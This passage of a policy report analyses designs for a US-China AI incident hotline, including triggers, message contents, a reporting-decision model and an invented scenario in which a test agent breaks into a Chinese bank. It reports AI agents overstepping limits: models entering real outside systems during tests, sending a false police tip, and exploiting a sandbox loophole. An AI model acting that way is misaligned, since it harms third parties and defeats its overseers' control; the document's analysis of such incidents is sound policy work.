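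On this evidence, the Shenzhen pledge resembles the Peru accord more than it builds on it. Peru may have made the idea familiar, but China had already called in its own documents for human control of weapons, and Trump's team had kept the American rule on nuclear decisions without promising Beijing anything. The action plan the two presidents ordered in Shenzhen could still change this if it includes a sentence on military AI in both Chinese and English. An officer whose drones had struck the wrong ship could then point to a rule that the other side had also accepted.

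## Designs for an AI incident channel

The US and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents but have not published its rules. Outsiders have been proposing rules since well before the agreement.

Ruhl wrote a Lawfare article on an AI hotline in June 2024, three weeks after the Geneva talks. It borrows from the US-Soviet hotline agreement of 1963 and nuclear accidents agreement of 1971, partly because such measures do not affect chip controls. Writing in the Substack newsletter Logogram after the Beijing summit of May 2026, Karson Elmgren and Koh provisionally recommended a small, voluntary line between civilian agencies. In September, Godek and Elmgren proposed a standing dialogue to write the rules for such a line.

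Tianjiao Jiang proposed a military hotline the same month, alongside Melanie Sisson's rule on cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a six-point plan for governing AI. It includes a secure line to Beijing modeled on the one to Moscow, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). The plan would need further action by Congress or the president to take effect.

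| Proposal | Line | Who runs it | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhl | New, or an agreement to use existing lines | Left open; covers civilian and military AI | AI accidents, plus advance notice of major training runs |
| Karson and Koh | New | Civilian agencies | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| Godek and Elmgren | Existing defense lines for military AI in the physical world, new procedures for the rest | Subgroups that include technical officials and companies | For the dialogue to decide |
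| Jiang | New | The two militaries | Unusual AI operations that could look like an attack |
| Cantwell | New | Left open | A major malfunction, loss of control or other serious incident that threatens either country's security |

Two other commentaries respond to the September agreement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology as the Washington summit ended, recommends that the two countries talk regularly. Lonergan, in War on the Rocks on 6 November, would judge the channel by whether it makes a rival less opaque and communication easier.

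### A new line or an existing one

Karson and Koh want a new line because the existing ones lack technical experts and agreed definitions, and because calls on the military link take too long to arrange. The link's notice period does not apply in a crisis, which weakens the complaint about speed. The existing lines do lack experts and definitions, but a government could also add both to a line it already has.

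Ruhl would accept either and hopes that calls about AI would help build a shared culture of using hotlines. The quickest route may be to add a paragraph on AI to the memorandum on crisis communications that the two militaries are already negotiating. The disadvantage is that Beijing has often not answered the military line, although a new line would also depend on Beijing answering.

A separate line also means the caller has to choose which line to use. Godek and Elmgren would keep the defense lines for military AI in the physical world, such as drones and ships, and have separate military and civilian experts deal with computer networks. That division works well for a drone, but it's less clear whom to call about an AI agent that enters a port's computers and stops the cranes that load both naval supplies and consumer goods.

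### Who should answer

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American desk, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests AI models. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, so it knows how to exchange urgent notices with a rival. CAISI has agreements with major American developers to test their models before release, and its staff would know whom to contact at the company involved. A State Department official could direct the desk, with a CAISI deputy.

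In Beijing, the foreign ministry would be the natural partner, but it lacks technical staff. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator, has such staff and is close to the top leadership. Karson and Koh hope that a message sent to CAC could reach experts "without first traveling up the political chain", and they consider letting CAC lead on the Chinese side. Their hope seems optimistic, because Carla Freeman's account of Chinese bureaucracy suggests that even if CAC's experts understood a warning within minutes, nobody would reply until the leadership had settled on a position.

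CAC may also have a different idea of what is dangerous. Lonergan notes that China sees the security risks of AI partly as risks to the Communist Party's rule. CAC might report an American chatbot spreading forbidden political material in China as an incident, but the State Department would refuse to discuss it. The rules would need to exclude speech explicitly.

Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts. CNAS (2026), by contrast, argues that military AI is the most tractable subject for talks because both governments want to avoid unintended escalation. Jiang argues for a military line because automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. The armed forces are also the only ones who can say what their own programs are doing.

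Each government probably needs both a civilian and a military desk, because a civilian official could not explain a drone's behavior and a colonel would know little about an accident in a California laboratory. Whichever desk receives a message first would have to pass it to the other within minutes. None of these plans puts the desk in the Treasury, so Bessent would have to hand over the line or borrow experts to staff it.

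### What should trigger a message

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, recommended before the September talks that the two governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns. The existing definitions are hard to apply during an emergency. Cantwell's "other serious incident" would let an official who wants to call report almost anything, but it gives a reluctant official no instruction. Karson and Koh's test, whether an incident will need a large-scale response, is firmer, but the answer may be unknown in the first hours.

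One scenario in Ruhl would fall outside the channel as Bessent described it in November, because the AI model belongs to neither the US nor China. In this scenario, China learns that a system built by a company in a third country is accumulating money on the world's stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure. The two governments may have only minutes to work together.

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, suggests a different comparison. A government launches a missile on purpose, whereas a disease spreads without anyone's orders, and early notice gives other countries time to protect themselves. Health officials already use a trigger based on this idea. Under the International Health Regulations, a government asks four questions about an outbreak:

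- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Could it spread to other countries?
- Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. An AI version could replace the question about trade with one about whether the event might look like an attack. Officials could then decide to send a warning long before anyone had assessed the total damage, though many minor events would also qualify.

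Ruhl suggests extending the duty beyond accidents to advance notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. This would reduce surprises, but it would also reveal to a rival how fast a company was moving. Ruhl's model was a rule in Biden's 2023 executive order that required companies to tell the US government about major training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Any such duty would also meet resistance from people who otherwise support a hotline. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, favors crisis channels but warns against a drift toward enforceable limits on AI companies. It points out that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. Notice of a training run doesn't restrict anyone, but it has little to do with emergencies, and officials could discuss it at a scheduled meeting.

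### What the first message should contain

Karson and Koh would restrict the channel to technical facts and keep disputes about blame off it. That is sensible, given that the two governments spent two days of the 2001 crisis arguing over who had hit whom. But the message should still say whose system was involved, because that is the first thing the receiver will want to know. A short notice might cover:

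- the AI system and who operates it
- what it has done so far, and when it began
- whether anyone has stopped it
- technical traces, such as network addresses, that the other side can check against its own records
- whom to call back, and when to expect an update

The two sides could borrow some of their vocabulary. Karson and Koh point to several existing frameworks, including *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The OECD designed its framework to help policymakers understand incidents in different settings and identify high-risk systems. A form with that purpose can have many detailed fields, but a duty officer reporting an emergency in the middle of the night will have to leave many of them blank.

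Jiang's proposal allows for this uncertainty. According to AsiaOne, one government could tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The third option may be the most useful, because a cautious official who would otherwise wait can choose it before anyone knows the cause.

The receiver also has to know the message is authentic. Software can now imitate a minister's voice, and an AI agent inside a ministry's network could send a false warning from a real mailbox. Coded signatures on a separate text line, and a second number to call back for confirmation, would stop most forgeries. The line should also work when ordinary networks fail, since the incident may have caused the failure. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues published their advice, has a project, CATALINK, to build a resilient communications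 system for preventing conflict.

A signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true. The technical traces help to confirm the account, because a false story would have to match records that only the victim holds. That is difficult to arrange in a few hours unless the sender was behind the intrusion. Some doubt remains even then, because a government that was behind it could supply accurate traces and still lie about the motive.

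### Deadlines and the duty to reply

Most of the experts would keep the channel voluntary. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents of concern, rather than detailed rules on what each side must disclose, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the same audience that arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. Brookings has also recommended that the two sides exchange information regularly without trading concessions.

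A voluntary channel gives Beijing less to bargain over. Karson and Koh expect American officials to worry that China will demand concessions for joining. They think the best protection against this is for both governments to see a benefit in the channel, and they find signs that China does. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

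But under a voluntary rule, a duty officer who reveals an embarrassing accident takes a personal risk. If the agreement says that a government "shall" warn, rather than "may", an officer who sends a warning is following orders. A duty to warn could therefore speed up honest warnings even though nobody could enforce it. However, Washington can hardly promise to report accidents that American companies have not told it about.

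A duty to acknowledge messages would be easier to accept. The receiver could have 30 minutes to confirm that a warning had arrived and six hours to say when a fuller answer would come. Neither reply would reveal anything about the incident. Written reports on the cause could follow after two days or more.

### Practice

The regular exchanges that Karson and Koh want would be easy to start if the two sides began with public information, as Chan suggested. For instance, each side could draft the notice it would have wanted to receive about the Hugging Face attack. Neither would have to disclose a secret, and they would soon find out whether they meant different things by "agent" or "contained".

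Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested more technical subjects at the same event, including how to test for loss of control, how to evaluate models that may behave differently when they recognize a test, and how to build sandboxes that can contain them. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends a working group that begins with sharing that requires little of either side and moves toward closer technical and political cooperation.

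These exchanges would prepare the experts, but decision-makers need practice too. Polite answers to test calls have not been enough on the military line, so a useful exercise would include a difficult question that a senior official must answer within an hour. The two governments could run the same scenario separately and compare results, which would reveal less about how they detect intrusions than a joint exercise would. After a real incident, the review that Godek and Elmgren propose would show whether the procedures had worked.

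### From the company to its own government

Most warnings to Beijing would start with a company's report to Washington. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes such reporting from everyday information sharing, which is continuous and depends on relationships. An incident report is a formal notice, usually required by a law or an agreement, sent to a government body after an event that meets set criteria. Karson and Koh call messages to China "notifications" because "reporting" suggests regulation, but their voluntary channel between governments would work much better with compulsory domestic reporting.

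Cantwell's plan combines the hotline with reporting of serious failures, independent safety audits before release and protection for employees who raise concerns, according to IANS. It would also make companies legally accountable for foreseeable harm, which could slow reporting because lawyers would want to review each report first. The US aviation regulator has dealt with a similar problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintended violations. A comparable rule could protect AI developers who report early while still holding them responsible for the accident.

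Existing reporting deadlines are also too long for an emergency line, because an AI agent can cross several networks in an afternoon. California's 2025 law on frontier models gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell an authority if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These limits may suit a regulator that wants an accurate account.

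The developer's own technical, legal and security teams usually lead the response to an incident, and the Frontier Model Forum says they benefit substantially from preparing for one. For an AI channel, this preparation should include getting the government desk's telephone number and naming an employee who may call it at night without the chief executive's approval.

### An agent in a bank's network

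An invented incident shows how these choices fit together. At 9 pm on a Friday in September, an AI company in San Francisco starts an overnight test in which an agent has to break into an imaginary bank. It is midnight in Washington and noon on Saturday in Beijing. An engineer has accidentally left the test network connected to the internet, and the agent finds a real Chinese bank with a similar name.

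By hour 2, mid-afternoon in Beijing, the agent has entered the bank through a server with a known flaw. The bank's security staff see an intruder trying dozens of methods a minute from rented computers in the United States. They assume a large, skilled team is at work and tell their regulator. The company's engineers are at home, and the test seems to be going well.

At hour 5 the agent reaches the system that processes card payments. The bank shuts the system down to protect it, and customers' cards stop working in three provinces. Chinese officials now have good reason to contact Washington, but this is the first point at which the message could be delayed. Bessent described a channel for warnings about a country's own models, but Beijing needs to ask about somebody else's. An official who wants to ask may also need permission from superiors who already suspect an attack and don't want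 to reveal what the bank has noticed.

At hour 9, when it is 6 am in San Francisco, an engineer checks the results, sees unfamiliar addresses and stops the agent. The company's lawyers and security staff then spend four hours working out what happened. They have reason to be careful, since the company may have broken the law in two countries. In Beijing it is late evening, and officials are discussing how to respond to an American attack.

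The company calls CAISI at hour 13, early on Saturday afternoon in Washington. If CAISI has nobody on duty at weekends, the message waits until Monday. If somebody answers, CAISI alerts the State Department, which wants to assure Beijing that the US government had nothing to do with the intrusion. A false assurance would ruin the channel, so the department first has to ask the intelligence agencies whether any of them has secretly broken into the same bank's systems. They will be reluctant to say, even to colleagues.

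Washington sends its notice at hour 18, which is 6 am on Sunday in Beijing. The bank could match the listed addresses with its own records in less than an hour. But first the foreign ministry has to find the right person at CAC, who has to reach the regulator and then the bank. If the duty officer has no authority to confirm receipt, Washington doesn't know whether anyone has read the notice. By now bank cards have been failing for 13 hours, and Chinese leaders have had only one explanation for it.

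This would be considerably shorter if the rules let Beijing send a question at hour 5 and include the intruder's network addresses. The American desk could then ask the owner of the rented computers who was using them. The company might stop the agent by hour 7, two hours before the engineer would have noticed anything. Beijing would reveal a little about what its bank could detect, but the addresses would be American ones that Washington could find anyway.

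The company could also call a 24-hour desk as soon as it stopped the agent. By hour 10, Washington could report that an agent under test at an American company appeared to have entered a Chinese bank's systems, that the company had stopped it, and that the cause was still under investigation. Washington would not have to wait for the intelligence agencies, because this notice would not mention them. It would arrive eight hours before the complete notice. Some early notices would be wrong, and the desk would have to correct them promptly to remain credible.

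### The disclosures of 2026 as test cases

In September, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) referred to a growing number of incidents involving frontier systems. Several resembled the invented incident. That summer, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta confirmed a similar case, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

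In October Anthropic added that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one case in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam.

The table shows whether each of these incidents would have called for a message if the victim had been Chinese. It includes OpenAI's two cases from the summer and a trigger, adapted from the health rules, that requires notice of any unexpected cross-border event.

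| Incident | Large-scale response needed (Karson and Koh) | Serious threat to security (Cantwell) | Unexpected and across a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | Probably not | Arguable | Yes |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Possibly | Probably | Yes |
| OpenAI model in a government health service | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Claude's false police tip | No | No | Yes |

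The strictest trigger would have produced at most one message in a year when several leading developers lost track of what their models were doing on other people's computers. The loosest would have had an American official use the emergency channel to alert a Chinese official to spam. A single threshold for every kind of message therefore works badly. Partly for this reason, Karson and Koh propose a three-tier framework that lets the channel operate differently in different cases.

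A simpler version would have two levels. Emergency calls would be for incidents that are still causing harm or could easily look like an attack, such as an agent inside a government network. A weekly written notice could cover the rest, including the false tip. These notices would also keep both desks in practice and help build their credibility.

All these triggers work only if somebody notices the incident. Nobody detected and reported the false police tip for two months, a delay that the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable". Even a hotline that delivered warnings in five minutes would not have made up for that delay. The engineer in the invented case was lucky to find the mistake the next morning. If the discovery had taken until November, Beijing would have had no warning when it decided how to respond to the intrusion.

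*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after its October findings. This lowers the risk of further accidents, but developers also have to detect the ones that still happen. An alarm triggered whenever an agent under test contacted an outside address could have alerted the San Francisco company within minutes, before the agent entered the bank.

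## Why a rivalry seen as a race makes a channel hard

A warning raised in a San Francisco laboratory can help China only if the US government decides to pass it on. Officials who think the two countries are in a race that only one can win will hesitate to do so, because an accident report would reveal something about what the leader's models can do and how badly their owner controls them.

### The case for racing

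The winner-takes-all argument depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research needed to build better AI. Suppose an American company, a year ahead of its Chinese rivals, builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. When the rivals build the same model a year later, the American company has made progress that would once have taken two years. The rivals are still one year behind by the calendar, but the gap between the models has doubled. If talks with Beijing had slowed the American company by three months, it would have had only nine months at the faster pace and made eighteen months of ordinary progress, six fewer than without the delay.

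Each further gain in speed would multiply the loss again. Eventually the leader might have cyberweapons and military systems that the follower could not defend against, and might use them to stop the follower from catching up. On this view, any talks that could slow the leader even slightly are a loss. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* disputes this conclusion but also sets out the moral argument for it, which is that the more important AI will be, the more it matters that free countries get it first.

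Trump holds a version of this view. He told reporters on 10 September 2026 that the United States would be in a very bad position if it did not win the race, and that it led China by about a year, according to 华侨网's *离谱！特朗普：人类灭绝？我就担心中国* (2026), a Chinese version of a CNBC report. Democrats have used the framing too. When DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, according to Liu and Widder's *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to pace AI development but argues that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

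Many leaders of the frontier laboratories also expect very powerful AI soon. Segal explains in *The AI Balance of Power* that they expect models to keep improving predictably with size, data and computing power, which could produce superintelligence, in the older sense, within three to five years. Segal wants the United States to keep its lead but doesn't treat that outcome as certain.

In May 2026, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, used the phrase "winner-takes-all race" in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* to describe how Washington thinks, without endorsing that view. He said there was "almost no support" among policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. The administration agreed to a dialogue and a channel four months later, so either opinion had changed or policymakers did not regard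 a warning line as governance.

### What a warning line costs the leader

The race argument assumes that the leader loses time, but a warning line takes almost none. A government needs a few officials to staff it and a contact at each company. Engineers at the company involved would have to find out what had gone wrong anyway. Astral Codex Ten concludes that much heavier safety measures would have an effect on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain". An emergency line should take less time than those measures.

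Accidents also harm the country leading the race. The country with the most capable agents will probably be the first to see new kinds of failure, and the best-known incidents of 2026 involved American models. If Beijing mistook such an incident for an attack, it would retaliate against the United States. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts warned that the race could drive all of humanity "off a cliff".

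Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which calls for American superiority and also warns that AI could escape human control. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI that was powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and soldiers. The question is fair, and someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly has more reason to want an emergency channel than someone who expects slow progress.

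The race can even make a warning more valuable. In March 2025 former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that an American bid for sole control of superintelligence could provoke Chinese retaliation, possibly a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. If both governments think such an attack is plausible, each will suspect the other whenever a data center fails for no obvious reason.

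Other critics reject the premise of the race. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down "complete BS". His claim is hard to test and would be crucial to a proposal for a pause, but a warning line doesn't depend on it because neither country has to slow down.

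### One race or several

Scott Kennedy, a specialist on the Chinese economy, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "believe there is no single race, but multiple races". In this account the United States concentrates on AGI, while China concentrates on spreading AI through manufacturing, robots and the internet of things. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the difference to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy. If this is right, the United States would give away less by reporting an accident than it would in a single race, because China is not pursuing the same goal.

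Money is one constraint on Chinese AI companies. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in May that investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. Chinese companies are also short of chips, and some heads of Chinese laboratories have said they may never catch up. But a company that lacks the money or chips to pursue AGI may still want it. Sheehan reported that some Americans suspect China's emphasis on applications is "a fake out" to hide an AGI program, though most insiders think Beijing's guidance to its companies shows what it really wants.

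Evidence from the autumn weakens the idea that Chinese companies are not competing at the frontier. In *从技术变革到全球治理*, an essay on AI governance, Zhou Li (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, came fourth out of 189 models in one independent ranking. Zhou concludes that the gap at the frontier keeps narrowing. Lonergan notes that China's five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

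Chinese developers also talk openly about recursive self-improvement. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". The post describes Chinese companies as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. That is one writer's impression, but it fits the evidence better than either extreme. Chinese companies are running several races, including the one at the frontier, partly because they lack the chips to concentrate on one.

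This makes the race framing more accurate than its critics allow, but it also makes a channel more useful. If Chinese laboratories build the same kinds of agents as American ones, they will have the same kinds of accidents, and Washington will need warnings as much as Beijing does. According to the American company Frontier Security, the Chinese model Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox during a cybersecurity test (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

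### When a government would report

A small model, which is this text's own, shows how the race affects the decision to report an accident. Let *p* be the chance that the other government wrongly blames this one if it stays silent, and *q* the chance if it sends a report. *L* is the loss from being blamed, such as sanctions or a retaliatory cyberattack, and *c* is the cost of disclosure, in secrets, embarrassment and bargaining power. Silence has an expected loss of *pL*, and a report has an expected loss of *qL* plus its cost *c*. The government therefore reports if

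(*p* − *q*)*L* > *c*.

If *p* = 0.20, *q* = 0.05 and *L* = 100, a report reduces the expected loss by 15. The government sends it if the harm from disclosure is 10 and stays silent if the harm is 20. These numbers are all invented, and the table changes one or two of them at a time.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *L* | Loss avoided | *c* | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.20 | 0.05 | 100 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
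| Race framing makes secrets dearer | 0.20 | 0.05 | 100 | 15 | 20 | No |
| The receiver distrusts reports | 0.20 | 0.12 | 100 | 8 | 10 | No |
| A minor incident | 0.20 | 0.05 | 40 | 6 | 10 | No |
| The race also makes accidents look like sabotage | 0.35 | 0.05 | 100 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| The other side has noticed nothing | 0.02 | 0.05 | 100 | −3 | 10 | No |

Seeing the rivalry as a race raises *c* because a report may show how capable a model is, and an official who thinks each month of lead is worth two will try hard to hide that. It also makes admitting a failure more embarrassing. Distrust raises *q* because the receiver may take the report for a cover story. When *c* is 10, the government stops reporting once *q* reaches 0.10.

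The fifth row shows that a government in a race will sometimes still report an accident. If its rival is quick to suspect sabotage, an alarming accident is worth explaining even when disclosure has serious disadvantages. Governments will therefore probably report frightening incidents and hide ordinary ones. This is a problem because a rival is more likely to believe reports of frightening incidents if it also receives reports of ordinary ones.

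The last row is the most troubling. When an agent has entered a foreign network and nobody there has noticed, silence looks safer than a report, even if disclosure itself carries no penalty. Yet a warning is most useful before any damage is done, and a government that thought only about blame for this one incident would not send it.

The model leaves out two reasons to send the warning anyway. A prompt warning can prevent harm, including harm that would later cause a crisis, and it makes later warnings more credible. Both benefits depend on officials looking beyond the present incident. Officials who think the race will be over in a few years will care less about their credibility in ten, so seeing the rivalry as a race gives them less reason to be honest as well as more to lose by it.

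Negotiators can change some of these numbers. A notice limited to network addresses, times and the name of a contact has a lower *c* than a full technical report. Including details that the receiver can check lowers *q*.

### Beijing's suspicion of a trap

Sullivan has said that Chinese officials see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. Chinese comments in 2026 suggest that the suspicion persists. According to Thorbecke, Beijing regards some calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that Americans were debating, and said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to "also feel the risks".

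A fuller statement appeared on 16 November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, accuses "individual countries", clearly meaning the United States above all, of using security as a pretext, imposing repeated rounds of export controls and forming exclusive clubs. Qing Yuan blames this for declining trust between major powers and for stalled cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. The essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

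Taken literally, that advice would postpone an AI incident channel, which is a sensitive subject. But Beijing had already agreed to the channel in September. Apparently it either did not see the proposal as a trap or thought the trap was harmless. The channel does not limit any capability, and it gives China the right to ask questions as well as the chance to answer them.

Software vulnerabilities, which the essay also discusses, would be a better place to start than the weather. The essay complains that countries have no common rules for reporting them, and that flaws in widely used open-source models damaged companies in dozens of countries in 2026 because information spread too slowly. A regular exchange about such flaws would give Beijing something it has asked for and help the Chinese companies that could not join Project Glasswing. American officials might object to helping those companies,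 because the same information helps hackers before it helps anyone repair a system.

### Chips for safety

Chinese officials turned the Geneva talks toward export controls, and the Qiushi essay still links the controls to the lack of cooperation on risk. Singer would reject the obvious bargain, in which Washington would sell more chips in return for Chinese safety measures. One danger is that Chinese developers would use the extra chips to train the models whose accidents worry Washington.

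Beijing's argument deserves more serious consideration than Washington usually gives it. A government that believes its rival is trying to keep it permanently behind has reason to doubt that rival's reassurances. In the model, export controls raise *q* for American messages, whatever else they achieve. That is a drawback of the policy, but it doesn't follow that Washington should offer chips in exchange for the channel, since both governments agreed to it with the controls in place.

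The Commerce Department tested that separation on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that a new rule restricts exports to data centers providing "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia. Companies will also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), which quotes the Wall Street Journal. The aim is to stop Chinese customers from remotely using chips located in those countries.

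Reports differ on when the restrictions take effect, perhaps because different provisions have different dates. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the data center rule takes effect after 90 days, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the department said its rule took effect on 19 November. Either way, Beijing learned of the restrictions just before the summit, and Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI risks. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) cites a risk analyst who saw room for an AI security hotline despite the chip curbs.

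This is encouraging evidence about the presidents, but it is weaker evidence about everyone below them, because nobody has shown that the officials who are supposed to write the channel's rules met that month. The restrictions also give companies a new reason to stay silent about accidents. Suppose a Chinese company rents American chips in Malaysia through a front company, and its AI agent escapes from there into an American hospital's network. Reporting the accident promptly would require the company to reveal that it had evaded export controls. Washington could reduce this problem by promising not to use incident notices as evidence in export cases, but such a promise would be hard to defend in Congress.

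### The copying dispute

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies so that it responds similarly. This costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. Developers often distill their own large models into smaller ones, but American companies forbid customers to distill their models into competing ones.

The American accusations grew more serious during 2026. In April a White House memorandum described "industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese actors but did not accuse Beijing of approving them. By September the FBI and two other US agencies thought that Chinese developers had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies said the practice had begun by late 2024. According to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026), they said the developers sent requests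 by several routes to get access that the American companies had not authorized, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share.

China's commerce ministry answered that distillation is a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In July the ministry had already said that many American companies distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). The technique is common, as the ministry says, but that doesn't answer the charge that Chinese companies gained access without authorization and broke the terms of use. American agencies, for their part, haven't released enough evidence to settle how much of China's progress came from copying.

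Because of the dispute, an American official will worry that a detailed warning about a model's behavior could help the companies trying to copy it, which raises *c*. The dispute also makes traffic easier to misread. Thousands of automated requests from unfamiliar accounts might be a copying campaign, an attack or an agent that has lost its instructions, and an American company that has come to expect copying may not consider the third possibility. Thorbecke would like companies and researchers to exchange safety information directly, which might be faster than going through governments, but the companies that would have the most to tell each other are on opposite sides of the dispute.

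Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026) said the accusation might complicate the coming summit. The two governments still announced their agreement on the channel less than three weeks later. An emergency notice can also leave out the information a copier wants. The receiver needs to know which computers an agent used and whether anyone has stopped it, but doesn't need the model's answers or a description of its training.

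Washington also has a safety interest here. The April memorandum said that those who copy American models deliberately remove their security protections. If that is true, some Chinese models have American abilities without American safeguards, and the United States has a particular reason to want Beijing to call when one of them misbehaves.

### Trump and global rules

In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination on its risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. China could reasonably ask why it should tell the United States about AI accidents when the United States rejects global rules for preventing them.

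Trump has treated a channel with Beijing differently from global regulation. He agreed to the channel in September while saying that he did not want new guardrails. On 20 November, the day after he spoke against global rules, he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs. These statements are hard to reconcile fully, but they suggest that Trump objects to foreign bodies that could constrain American companies, rather than to every arrangement with Beijing.

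The greater risk from Trump's position may be inside the US government. In September he said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating concerns about AI, as CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reports. An official who wants to tell Beijing that an American AI agent has escaped would be telling the president that one of those concerns had come true. That strengthens the case for requiring such notices.

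### False and self-serving alerts

A government could use a warning line to lie. It could pass off a deliberate intrusion as an accident, or falsely claim to have evidence that a rival's model is dangerous, hoping the rival would shut the model down and lose time. The more strongly a government believes it is in a race, the more it would expect to gain from such a trick.

Honest warnings can be self-serving too. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, argues that people should take Anthropic's warnings about AI seriously but not let them become cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. A company that says its model is dangerously powerful is also advertising the model, and rules that follow from its warning may burden smaller competitors more than the company itself. Chinese officials who suspect such motives will give less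 weight to a message that begins with an American company's account of its own product.

The channel has not visibly begun to work, so no false alert is on record, and the fear of one rests on reasoning and on the two governments' habits. Simple rules would remove some of the temptation to send one. Governments could limit warnings to systems that their own companies or agencies run, and use a separate form for questions about other systems. They could also forbid demands on the line. The receiver can check a warning such as "our agent entered your bank from these addresses", but not a demand such as "your new model is dangerous, stop it", which belongs in the scheduled talks.

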